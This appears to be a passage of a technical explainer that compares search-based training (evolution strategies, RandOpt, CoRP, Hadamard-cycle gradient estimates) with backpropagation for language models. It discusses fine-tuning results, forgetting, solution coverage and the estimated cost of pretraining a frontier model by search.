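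The best entry beat an Adam baseline but used a different optimizer. Q Labs reports that backpropagation with that same optimizer still does better. The choice of optimizer can therefore explain the entire win over Adam, and the remaining gap is the performance lost by estimating the gradient without a backward pass.

The speedups in the record came from several kinds of changes. Some entrants found better ways to measure each unit's effect on the loss. Others split the work across GPUs, wrote faster low-level code, averaged the weights near the end of training or chose more structured starting weights. Several of these changes would also speed up backpropagation, so a 4,000-fold gain over Dust overstates how much forward-only training has gained on backpropagation.

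The task is also small enough to encourage narrow tuning. Q Labs says most records refined the previous one and suited this particular setting, and that training at larger scale will require more fundamental changes. At the end of the ten days, it announced that both tracks would move from 10 million to 30 million tokens.

### Are the winning entries still search?

The largest improvement on both tracks came from an entry that replaced random noise with a Hadamard cycle, a fixed set of perturbations made up of +1s and −1s that are all perpendicular to one another.

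The two-weight example from earlier shows the difference. At the starting point (1, 1), the true gradient is (2, 6). A Hadamard cycle for two values has two perturbations, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the slopes along them are 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 − 6 = −4. Multiplying each perturbation by its slope and averaging gives

(8 × (1, 1) − 4 × (1, −1)) / 2 = (2, 6)

This is the exact gradient, computed from one slope for each unknown value. The same holds for a layer with 1,024 outputs and a cycle of 1,024 perturbations, as long as the perturbations are small enough for the loss to be nearly linear. With 1,024 random noise vectors, the estimate would typically have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the gradient, and reaching 0.9 would take more than 4,000 vectors. An earlier entry had already used part of this method by making the random draws perpendicular to one another.

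Q Labs describes the Hadamard entry as measuring the credit of every neuron at every token without a population. It is still a zeroth-order method, because it uses only values of the loss. But it is hard to call it search, because the perturbations are fixed in advance, no copies compete, and the method doesn't rely on luck. It is a more efficient version of the oldest way to find a gradient, which is to change each number slightly in turn and measure how the loss changes. It works here because a layer has far fewer outputs than weights.

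Other entries move closer to backpropagation. Q Labs describes one that computes an error signal only at the top of the network and reuses it for every block below. This makes sense in a Transformer because skip connections carry each block's output upwards unchanged, in addition to the routes through later blocks. Reusing the signal amounts to a backward pass that counts only the direct route and ignores the derivatives through later blocks. The Hadamard entry freezes attention while it measures, so it misses the effect a token has on other tokens through attention. Later entries added probes of future tokens to recover some of that effect, and they outperformed backpropagation with Adam.

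These entries have made forward-only training more accurate by approximating the gradient better. This may help on chips that can only run networks forwards, or in networks with a component that has no derivative. It gives little reason to expect that search will find solutions that gradient descent misses, because an optimizer that receives an accurate gradient will follow much the same path however the gradient was computed. Ill-conditioning also slows the optimizer just as much, which helps explain why a new optimizer mattered so much in a contest about training without backpropagation.

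## Why does search work on models that are already trained?

Search works on trained models because pretraining leaves many nearby weight settings that do better at a particular task. In models with billions of weights, small random changes help so often that a search can find a useful direction by testing 30 altered copies of the model, and even random guessing finds improvements. Good settings are far too rare around the random weights of an untrained model for this kind of search to work.

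### From a test of benchmarks to a training method

In 2001, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sepp Hochreiter and Yoshua Bengio found that guessing weights at random could solve some standard test problems for neural networks from scratch. They took this as a sign that those problems were too easy to show whether a method could learn anything difficult.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, recall this episode and report that guessing now works on a problem developers care about, which is adapting a pretrained language model to a task. They explain it with solution density, the probability that Gaussian noise of scale σ, added to every weight, raises a model's score s by at least a margin m:

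δ(m) = P[s(θ + σε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

With σ at 0.001, they measured density in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Density rose with model size for every margin they tried, including a gain of 5%. For m = 0, density is the share of noisy copies that at least matched the original. Between the smallest model and the largest, this share rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown. Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that equals a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3.

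If noise only changed which questions a model got right, about half the copies would match or beat the original by chance. Much of the rise therefore shows only that large models tolerate noise. The rise at the 5% margin is better evidence that real improvements become common.

The quadratic formula used earlier for smoothing suggests why density can be high. Noise changes a task's loss by σgᵀε, which is as likely to help as to hurt, plus a penalty of about (σ²/2) tr(H) that nearly every copy pays. A copy beats the original when the slope term outweighs the penalty, which happens when a standard normal number exceeds

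σ tr(H) / (2|g|)

If this threshold is close to 0, about half the copies improve. At 1, 16% improve, and at 3, about 0.1% do. Pretraining minimizes the average loss over all kinds of text, so it can leave a slope for any single task, and density is high where that slope is large compared with the total curvature. Fine-tuning reduces the slope, so density should fall, as it did in the Sudoku run where almost no copies beat the unperturbed model. A slope alone can't produce a share well above half, because noise must then raise the score on average. Gan and Isola describe the large models as sitting in a dip in accuracy, surrounded by weights that are more accurate.

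The improvements are narrow. When Gan and Isola ranked 500 noisy copies on seven tasks, copies that did well on one task often did badly on others, and the rankings agreed less for larger models.

A much smaller experiment shows how pretraining creates this neighborhood, which Gan and Isola call a thicket. They trained a simple network to predict the next value of a curve, made 1,000 noisy copies and asked each to continue a straight line:

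| Pretraining | What the noisy copies did |
|---|---|
| None | Noise hardly changed the predicted curve, and no copy came close |
| Waves, lines, steps and other curves | Copies continued the line in many different ways, some of them correct |
| Straight lines only | The original was already right, so noise could not help |

So guessing needs a model that has learned many behaviors but has not settled on the one the task requires.

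### RandOpt: 5,000 guesses and a vote

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method called RandOpt:

1. Make 5,000 copies of the model, adding Gaussian noise at one of a few scales to each.
2. Score every copy on the same 200 training examples.
3. Keep the best 50.
4. To answer a new question, run all 50 and take the most common answer.

Training is very fast with enough hardware because no step depends on an earlier one. On 200 Nvidia GH200 chips, 2,000 guesses took 3.2 minutes and raised the Countdown score of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, from about 65% to 70%. With 5,000 guesses, the score reached 85%.

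Gan and Isola compare RandOpt with ES and two gradient-based reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and PPO, and say that all four used the same training compute. Their published settings do not quite support this. RandOpt and ES each score about a million answers using only forward passes. By their formula, GRPO takes four times as much arithmetic per answer. Its 200 steps, with 1,024 questions per step and 8 answers per question, come to 6.6 times RandOpt's total compute. If the 1,024 counts answers instead of questions, GRPO's total is about 0.8 times RandOpt's. PPO used about half as much compute as RandOpt.

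Once in use, RandOpt takes 50 times as much computation per answer as a single model, because it runs 50 models for every question. Voting also needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, so it does not extend easily to tasks like writing a story.

One remedy is to train a single model on the ensemble's answers. Gan and Isola had the 50 copies write 25,000 responses to 500 training questions, kept the responses to the harder questions and fine-tuned the original model on them. This raised the GSM8K accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion weights from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the ensemble's 76.4%. It added only about 2% to the training compute, but the fine-tuning used gradient descent.

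### Folding the guesses into one model

*Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) combines the guesses without gradients. Its method, CoRP, starts from 500 noisy copies, a tenth as many as RandOpt uses. It averages the noise vectors of the best copies, giving more weight to higher scores, and then averages again with more weight on vectors that agree with the first average. It applies the update only if the new model also does better on held-out examples, and it can then repeat the process from the updated model. The first average is close to an ES update, so CoRP is closer to ES than to blind guessing.

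The second average matters because good copies have less in common than one might expect. For each of 25 combinations of model and task, Zhang and colleagues split the best copies into two random halves and compared them. The average directions of the two halves agreed reliably in only 10 combinations, though a wider group of shared directions appeared in all 25.

Their scores for PPO, GRPO and RandOpt with 50 votes are almost identical to Gan and Isola's, so the two sets of results can go in one table. It gives the average gain over the original model, across five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and five tasks in mathematics, programming and writing:

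| Method | Final answer | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| RandOpt, best guess only | Single | 1.6 |
| PPO | Single | 5.8 |
| GRPO | Single | 6.9 |
| CoRP | Single | 8.1 |
| ES | Single | 12.9 |
| Original model | Majority vote | 2.7 |
| RandOpt, best 50 | Majority vote | 14.4 |
| ES | Majority vote | 15.0 |

Using only the best-scoring copy barely helps. When 5,000 copies are tested on only 200 examples, much of the top score is luck. If all the copies were equally good, got half the questions right and made independent mistakes, the top one would score about 13 points above its true accuracy. Voting among 50 copies averages out much of this luck. ES, which makes repeated small updates, gets nearly as much improvement with one answer per question as RandOpt gets with 50, so it is the better kind of search for a model that many people will use.

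However, the gradient baselines in this table are weak. GRPO left Meta's Llama-3.1-8B at 10.0% on Countdown, slightly below its starting score. Qiu and colleagues got about 50% using GRPO with the same model and task.

Some of the gains are also superficial. Gan and Isola broke down RandOpt's score of 86.7% on GSM8K for a model with 3 billion weights. Of that score, 19.0 percentage points came from questions the original model had solved but answered in a format the grader rejected, and 12.3 came from questions it had got wrong. Formatting therefore accounts for about 60% of the improvement. Much of GRPO's gain also came from formatting. RandOpt's figures imply that the original model scored about 56%, far below the 79.8% in the main results, so the two tests evidently used different grading.

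### Fine-tuning billions of weights with 30 copies

Qiu and colleagues made the strongest early case for ES as a fine-tuning method. On Countdown, it beat every gradient-based version they ran:

| Model | Before | Best gradient-based result | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
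| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Every method scored 3 million answers, which for ES meant 30 copies of the model, each tried on 200 puzzles in each of 500 updates. The gradient methods also ran backward passes, so ES used less arithmetic. The team used the same settings for all the ES runs but tuned PPO and one version of GRPO separately for each model. The strongest rivals ran on a software library called VERL, mostly with its default settings.

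The choice of software affected the scores more than the choice of method. On the model with 1.5 billion weights, one implementation of GRPO reached 14.8% and another 27.8%, a gap twice as large as the one between ES and its best rival. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on that model with matched batch sizes, using 30 answers per question for GRPO and 30 copies of the model for ES. GRPO scored 56.4% and ES 53.0%. GRPO won in seven of their eight combinations of model and task, usually by 3 or 4 points, but by 37.6% to 15.2% on Countdown with the smallest Llama model. Both groups found ES competitive, but Qiu and colleagues' claim that it is better did not hold up in this replication.

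Qiu and colleagues also report results on other puzzles and on mathematics tests, but without a matched comparison. ES raised a 14-billion-weight model's score from 0.2% to 29.5% on the original ARC-AGI, a test of inferring rules from colored grids. It raised a 3-billion-weight model's score from about 2% to between 66% and 70% on small Sudoku puzzles. On harder mathematics, ES roughly matched published models that other groups trained with reinforcement learning. But Qiu and colleagues chose which saved ES models to report partly by their scores on the test problems, which favors ES.

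Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with GRPO using the same hardware and time, not the same number of answers. On one GPU, a recurrent model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. EGGROLL also beat GRPO on GSM8K with a model of 7 billion weights, where it scored far more answers at a time than GRPO had memory for. These results show that EGGROLL makes better use of a GPU with these models, but not that it learns more from each answer.

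Why are 30 copies enough? A small effective rank is one explanation, and Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, add a more direct test. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K with populations from 8 to 64 and compared training rewards, which run from 0 to 1, after 300 updates:

| Model size | Reward with 16 copies | Reward with 64 copies | Difference |
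|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 0.494 | 0.529 | 0.035 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.839 | 0.844 | 0.005 |
| 3 billion | 0.900 | 0.903 | 0.003 |

The larger models needed no more copies than the smallest, and perhaps fewer. They also started much closer to a perfect score, so population size could make less difference to their scores.

The searches covered fewer independent directions than the number of weights suggests. Qiu and colleagues' code and Gan and Isola's code both restarted the random number generator for every layer or weight matrix, so matrices of the same shape received identical noise. This made little difference in a check with RandOpt, where accuracy was 54.0% with repeated noise and 55.6% with independent noise.

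### Does ES erode what the model already knew?

Fine-tuning a model on one task can make it worse at others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Qiu and colleagues had reason to expect little forgetting from ES. They rewarded a model only for short answers, and gave ES and GRPO the same number of attempts per question and the same number of updates. GRPO sometimes trained the model to produce brief nonsense unless a penalty kept its outputs close to the original model's. ES never did, even without such a penalty.

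Abdi and colleagues then reported the opposite. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 200 Countdown puzzles and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. With ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed steady. After 500 updates, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO.

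In August 2026 Ba and colleagues disagreed. They used four models and larger training sets, and matched the arithmetic by giving ES 32 copies and GRPO 8 answers per question. For the three models trained on GSM8K, these are the average scores on five other tasks, with one attempt per question and with 32 attempts of which at least one must be right:

| Model | One attempt: before | GRPO | ES | 32 attempts: before | GRPO | ES |
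|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 35.1 | 35.9 | 35.2 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 37.3 | 39.6 | 38.8 | 74.7 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 53.8 | 54.7 | 53.3 | 80.0 | 78.4 | 80.2 |

There is no catastrophic loss here, but the models also learned less of the training task with ES, which gave them less occasion to forget. On GSM8K, ES raised the smallest model's score from 70.3% to 73.2%, while GRPO raised it to 78.1%. The largest model's score fell slightly under ES, from 91.8% to 91.0%.

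Ba and colleagues attribute the earlier result to overfitting on a small training set. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, offer a mechanism that explains more of the evidence. ES rescales its scores to the same spread at every update, so each update moves every weight by a random amount of about α/√N even when the scores carry no information. Over T updates, these movements add up as in a random walk, to about α√(T/N) per weight, so the total length of the change in a model with d weights should be α√(dT/N).

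They trained a model with 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn, using 30 copies and 100 updates per task. A pure random walk predicts the distance almost exactly:

| Updates so far | Length predicted by a random walk | Length measured for ES | Length measured for GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.2 |
| 300 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.7 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.8 |

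Almost all of the weights' movement is noise, and the part that improves the task is too small to show in the total. The noise is harmless along flat directions, but a direction that is flat for Countdown may be steep for general knowledge. By the quadratic formula, drift of this size adds about (α²T/2N) tr(H) to the loss on another task, where H is that task's Hessian. The damage grows with every update, even after the trained task stops improving. This matches the decline Abdi and colleagues saw after Countdown accuracy levelled off.

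It could also explain why the studies disagree. The drift follows from the settings for Abdi and Hoy's groups. Ba and colleagues report what share of weight changes fell below various sizes, and those shares fit bell curves with standard deviations of about 0.0008 to 0.0012:

| Experiment | Typical change per weight | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ba and colleagues | 0.0008 to 0.0012 | No broad loss |
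| Abdi and colleagues, 500 updates | 0.0020 | HellaSwag down about 10% |
| Hoy and colleagues, 4 × 100 updates | 0.0027 | General knowledge down 3.7 points, instruction-following up 2.2 |
| Hoy and colleagues, 4 × 300 updates | 0.0047 | Clear losses on tasks learned earlier |

The damage depends on the square of the drift, which was about three to six times as large for Abdi and colleagues as for Ba and colleagues. The models and tests differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but the comparison of 100 and 300 updates within one study also suggests that more drift does more damage. Overfitting may contribute too, since both groups that found losses trained on only 200 examples per task.

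The penalty for moving away from the original model does not seem to explain GRPO's stability. Abdi and colleagues used this penalty, but Hoy and colleagues trained without it, and GRPO still gained 0.8 points on general knowledge while ES lost 3.7.

If drift causes the forgetting, the amount of forgetting depends on the search settings. Squared drift is proportional to α²T/N and steady progress is proportional to αT, where α is the learning rate, T is the number of updates and N is the population size. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of updates would halve the squared drift and keep the same progress, and so would doubling the population. Either change doubles the computation.

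### More problems solved in many attempts

The 32-attempt columns in the table from Ba and colleagues measure solution coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 32 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving each problem scores 10% on a single attempt, but solves about 97% of problems given 32. A model that always solves the same 30% of problems and never the rest scores 30% however often it tries. Coverage matters when something can check the answers, as in programming or formal proof.

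GRPO tends to narrow coverage because it makes answers that succeeded more likely and correct answers that rarely appear in its samples less likely. In 15 of 18 comparisons on the models trained on GSM8K, GRPO ended with lower coverage than the original model at both 16 and 32 attempts. ES avoided this on average, but its gains in coverage were small, between 0.2 and 2.2 points on the tasks in the table.

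Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, who work in the same laboratory as Qiu, found the pattern in models with up to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, ES usually overtook reinforcement learning from about the second attempt. They also counted problems gained and lost on three mathematics tests for a model with 7 billion weights:

| | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|
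| ES | 84 | 24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 52 | 106 |

By these counts, ES also solved more new problems, which answers the objection that it keeps its coverage only because it learns less. However, another group had trained and published the reinforcement-learning model, so its settings and compute did not match those used for ES. Hayes and colleagues also relied on published competing models for their comparisons at larger sizes.

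They attribute the broader coverage to the averaging in ES, which favors weights whose neighbors also perform well. Even so, ES ended in the same basin of the loss as GRPO, a gradient method, although the two had moved the weights in nearly perpendicular directions. Hoy and colleagues blended the weights of their ES and GRPO models in various proportions, and the blends worked about as well as either model.

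### Why this does not carry over to random weights

RandOpt fails without pretraining. When Gan and Isola ran it on untrained networks of every size they had, Countdown accuracy stayed near zero. It also did nothing for GPT-2, an early model with about 0.1 billion weights, and little for a model with 0.5 billion. Gains became large at around 1.5 billion weights, then shrank as the models became good at the task before any search.

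Search has very little to select on when it starts from a random network. The network produces gibberish, so every altered copy scores zero on Countdown. The copies do differ in how well they predict the next token, which makes pretraining by search possible. But the network then has to learn spelling, grammar and facts together, and many more directions in weight space matter than when search adjusts one skill in a trained model.

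A firmer limit is the amount of information that search extracts from the data. The random noise contains no information about the task, so a search can learn only from the scores. RandOpt chooses 50 copies out of 5,000, which takes about 400 bits, or 50 bytes, to record, and that choice is all it learns from its training examples. A Countdown run by Qiu and colleagues uses 15,000 scores, one per copy per update, which fill 60 kilobytes at four bytes each. That can be enough to select among a model's existing behaviors, but 60 kilobytes can't hold a language model's vocabulary and general knowledge. A search from random weights has to get all of that from its scores, so it needs vastly more of them, however well it chooses its noise.

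## What would search cost at the size of the largest models?

Training a model as large as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would cost about $470 billion with a thousand perturbed copies per update, compared with $1.4 billion with gradients. This assumes that both methods make the same number of updates and that every copy reads all the text. With a million copies, the cost would be $470 trillion, roughly four times the world's annual economic output. Dividing the text among the copies would cut the cost steeply but make every update noisier. The cost of useful updates depends mostly on the effective rank of the loss during pretraining, for which there is only indirect evidence.

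### The size of a frontier run

OpenAI used almost 10²⁷ additions and multiplications to train GPT-6 Astra, according to Bhatia's *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (2026). That is about 48 times the figure for GPT-4, from 2023. Both numbers are estimates, because the large companies don't publish such details. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) traces them to Epoch AI, a research organization. Epoch AI either multiplies the number of chips by their running time and the speed the chips actually reach, or assumes 6 operations per weight per token. The second method needs a correction for models that use only some of their weights on each token.

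A rough check using the number of chips gives a similar answer. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026) reports that OpenAI pretrained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, in its largest training run so far. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100s would take about ten months to do 10²⁷ operations. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are roughly two and a half times as fast, so the same number would take about four months.

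Some leading models are trained with far fewer than 10²⁷ operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used under 10²⁶. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), this includes the training after pretraining. In a reply there, the commentator Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" leaves room for bigger models, and guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. So 10²⁷ is near the top of the current range. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, every cost below would be a tenth as large.

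### A scenario and its variants

The following is a scenario, not a forecast. Treat all 10²⁷ operations as pretraining with gradients. Suppose that both methods run on H100s at 40% of peak speed, and that an H100 costs $2 an hour, an assumed round price. Every copy reads the whole batch, and search makes as many updates as gradient descent. Since a gradient takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, N evaluations per update multiply the computation by N/3:

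| Method | Computation compared with gradients | H100-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 1 | 80,000 | $1.4 billion |
| Search, 30 copies | 10 | 800,000 | $14 billion |
| Search, 1,000 copies | 333 | 27 million | $470 billion |
| Search, 1 million copies | 333,333 | 27 billion | $470 trillion |

Epoch AI's analysis concluded that training runs longer than about nine months are a poor investment, so most of the extra work has to come from extra chips. A search with 1,000 copies would need about 36 million H100s running for nine months. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so even with every AI chip in existence, it would have had only seven to ten times as much.

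Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At those rates, a 333-fold increase takes five to six years. But gradient methods can use the new chips too. Epoch AI found that developers have increased the training compute of frontier language models about fivefold a year since 2020. A developer with 333 times Astra's computing power could use it to train a model with gradients, and the increase would be seven times as large as the one from GPT-4 to Astra.

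The multiple changes if the copies split the batch or the search needs a different number of updates. It equals N/3, times the share of the batch that each copy reads, times the number of updates relative to gradient descent:

| Copies | Share of the batch each copy reads | Updates compared with gradient descent | Computation compared with gradients | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | All | Half as many | 167 | $230 billion |
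| 1,000 | All | 32 times as many | 10,700 | $15 trillion |
| 1,000 | One tenth | The same | 33 | $47 billion |
| 1,000 | One thousandth | The same | 0.33 | $0.5 billion |
| 1,048,576 | One sixteenth | The same | 22,000 | $31 trillion |

MeZO took 32 times as many steps as Adam to fine-tune OPT-13B. The last row uses the population and batch split from Sarkar and colleagues' pretraining experiment. That experiment took only 180 times as many GPU-hours as its baseline, but unlike a frontier run, the baseline probably left most of its GPU idle.

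The method in one row of the table uses less compute than gradient descent. If 1,000 copies of the model each read a different thousandth of the batch, together they make one forward pass over it and no backward pass, but the resulting update is lower in quality.

### How many copies would an update need?

Suppose the model uses all its weights on every token and trains on 20 tokens per weight. By the rule of 6, 10²⁷ operations are then enough to train about 2.9 trillion weights on 58 trillion tokens. An update computed from a million noise vectors would have a cosine of about 0.0006 with the gradient, and reaching a cosine of 0.5 would take nearly a trillion vectors.

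That is too pessimistic if most directions are flat. In the theory of Malladi and colleagues, matching one gradient step takes about r + N + 1 vectors, where r is the effective rank and N is the number of copies. If r is 30, roughly what MeZO's fine-tuning runs suggested, a search with 30 copies would do about 20 times the arithmetic of gradient descent, and the scenario would cost $29 billion. If r is a million, the search would do at least about 333,000 times the arithmetic of gradient descent, however many copies it used.

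The pretraining experiments suggest that r is well above 30. When Chaubard and colleagues gave search a fixed number of GPU-hours, it made little difference whether each update used 64 perturbations or 1,024. The theory predicts this when the number of perturbations is well below r, so r was probably above 1,000 even in a model with 8 million weights. If r were 1,000 in the largest models, the multiple would be at least 333.

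Even this flatters search, because the theory compares it with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW or Muon.

When noise is added to a layer's outputs instead of its weights, a full Hadamard cycle takes one perturbation per output, or 16,384 for a layer with 16,384 outputs. If each perturbation needed a complete forward pass, measuring that one layer would take about 5,500 times the arithmetic of a gradient. Dust can avoid much of this work by using far fewer random samples, and some entries in Q Labs' contest do so by reusing one measurement for many layers. If the contest's 1.6-second record ran on eight H100s, it used at most 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations at their peak 16-bit speed. That is less than six times what backpropagation needs for a full pass through the contest's 10 million tokens, though backpropagation would probably reach the target loss before the pass ended. But reusing a measurement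 this way ignores the derivatives through later blocks, and a frontier model has many more blocks.

### Can the copies share the text?

A batch is only a sample of the training text, so even an exact gradient computed from it contains some error. Search amplifies this error. Let B be the number of tokens in the batch, and W the number that all the copies read between them, counting repeats. One update then takes W/(3B) times the arithmetic of a gradient. Let g be the average gradient over all the text, and V the average squared distance between g and the gradient from a single token. For a linear loss with d weights and N noise vectors, the expected squared error of the update is about

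(d + 1) × (|g|²/N + V/W) + V/B

Backpropagation has only the last term, V/B. If the copies split the batch, W equals B and the error from sampling the text is d + 2 times as large as backpropagation's. Adding copies reduces |g|²/N but does not change this error. The half-billion-dollar row in the table carries this larger error, which the table does not show.

For a fixed total amount of text processed, W, many copies that each process a little do better than a few that each process a lot, because N is larger. The million-copy scenario, in which every copy processes the whole batch, is therefore wasteful. But splitting the text more finely can't reduce V/W. Reducing the sampling error to twice that of backpropagation requires W to be about d times B, which takes d/3 times as much arithmetic as backpropagation. Errors along flat directions do little harm, so the practical multiple is closer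 to r/3.

The same formula gives another rough estimate of r, the effective rank. In Sarkar and colleagues' follow-up tests, adding more text per update stopped helping much once there was one sequence for every 4,096 copies. More text shrinks only V/B, which stops mattering when W/B is below about r, so r was probably in the thousands for that network. If r is 4,096, the multiple is about 1,400 and the cost is $1.9 trillion. But r could be very different in a frontier model, because the test network had only 4.9 million weights and was trained on win, loss or tie results instead of exact loss values.

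### Updates that have to wait for one another

Copies of the model can run in parallel, but each update needs the scores from the one before. Khona and colleagues' standard batch was 25 million tokens, which would divide the 58 trillion tokens into 2.3 million updates. Finishing in nine months would allow about 10 seconds per update, or about 0.3 seconds if search needed 32 times as many updates. In that time, the machines would have to pass the text through every layer of a model whose 16-bit weights alone fill more than 70 H100s, then exchange scores and rebuild the weights.

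A bigger population reduces the number of updates. Under the effective-rank theory, a population with N equal to r needs twice as many updates as gradient descent. It also takes twice the total arithmetic of a very small population, which is reasonable for a developer with a deadline and enough chips.

### Memory for attention

A Transformer with 100 layers of width 16,384 has about 320 billion weights. Its cache takes 6.6 megabytes per token with full 16-bit keys and values. One answer of 10,000 tokens therefore takes 66 gigabytes, most of an H100's memory.

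Key-value caches matter less in pretraining because the text already exists. A copy can process all the positions together, one layer at a time, and discard each layer's keys and values after using them. Large caches build up when copies write answers, as in reinforcement learning. GRPO also needs a cache for each answer, but its answers to the same question can share the question's part. For a 500-token question and a 10,000-token answer, that part is about 5% of the cache.

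### Extrapolating from small models

Developers test a new method on small models and fit a scaling law, a curve that predicts the loss at larger sizes. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says a lab wants to be sure it has "algorithmically got the right thing" before it pays for a long pretraining run. He was talking about training in general, but the point applies strongly to search.

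The largest model in the Dust experiments had 243 million weights, and the longest training run used 20 million tokens. The model in the scenario has about 12,000 times as many weights and is trained on 2.9 million times as much text. A curve fitted to the small runs would have to hold over that whole range. Researchers disagree about whether Muon's advantage over AdamW survives an increase from 100 million weights to 1.2 billion, and Muon differs from AdamW much less than search differs from backpropagation. It is encouraging that Dust's estimated gradients stayed well aligned with exact ones up to 1 billion tokens, but the scenario uses 58,000 times as much text as that.

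### What could lower the bill

Search can run on cheap, low-precision hardware. Sarkar and colleagues argue that evolution strategies can train a model directly in the number format it will use when deployed, while backpropagation needs special care at low precision. They demonstrated such training by pretraining an 8-bit integer network. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, which would cut the multiple for 1,000 copies from 333 to 167. In the discussion that backslashN started, Nesov puts the speedup at 4.4 times for 8-bit floating-point numbers on Nvidia's coming Rubin chips, which would cut the multiple to 76. But gradient training can also use 8-bit numbers, so search's advantage shrinks as developers learn to do that reliably.

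Chips built for inference may offer more. Bogaart and colleagues note that inference performance can improve much more than raw arithmetic speed suggests. Part of that improvement comes from faster memory, which would help pretraining by search less if the copies share weights. Even if a specialized chip cut the price of a forward pass by 90%, search with 1,000 copies would still cost 33 times as much as training with gradients.

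Distant machines could also share the work, since a million scores take up 4 megabytes, while a gradient with 2.9 trillion entries takes up 5.8 terabytes. Sarkar and colleagues used results that compact in pretraining, but only for a small network. For a frontier model, every site would still need enough chips to hold all the weights and would have to rebuild each update. Sharing the work would let a developer rent idle chips in many places, perhaps at a discount, but it would not reduce the amount of arithmetic.

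Smaller populations would reduce the computation that search needs. Ba and colleagues conclude that evolution strategies need fewer copies when the language model is larger, but they tested this only in fine-tuning. The pretraining evidence comes from Dahal and colleagues, who found that larger models made better use of a given population. They added noise to layer outputs, so their result may not apply when noise is added to the weights.

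Fine-tuning a frontier model by search is already affordable. Qiu and colleagues scored 3 million answers in each of their main runs. If each answer had 1,000 tokens and the model used a trillion weights per token, generating them would take 6 × 10²¹ operations and cost about $8,400 at the scenario's price. Generating text token by token uses chips less efficiently, so the real cost might be ten times higher, which a large developer could still easily afford.

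### Who expects it to scale?

Q Labs is the most explicit advocate of search for pretraining and calls replacing backpropagation with a much better algorithm "inevitable". In October 2026 it predicted that Dust could become another 1,000 times more efficient if researchers designed the optimizer, training schedule and credit assignment together, and probably the architecture and hardware as well. Entrants in its contest soon cut training time by more than a factor of 1,000 without changing the architecture, but Q Labs did not treat this as evidence that the methods were ready for large models. It singled out designing the optimizer together with the gradient estimator as a promising way to make them ready.
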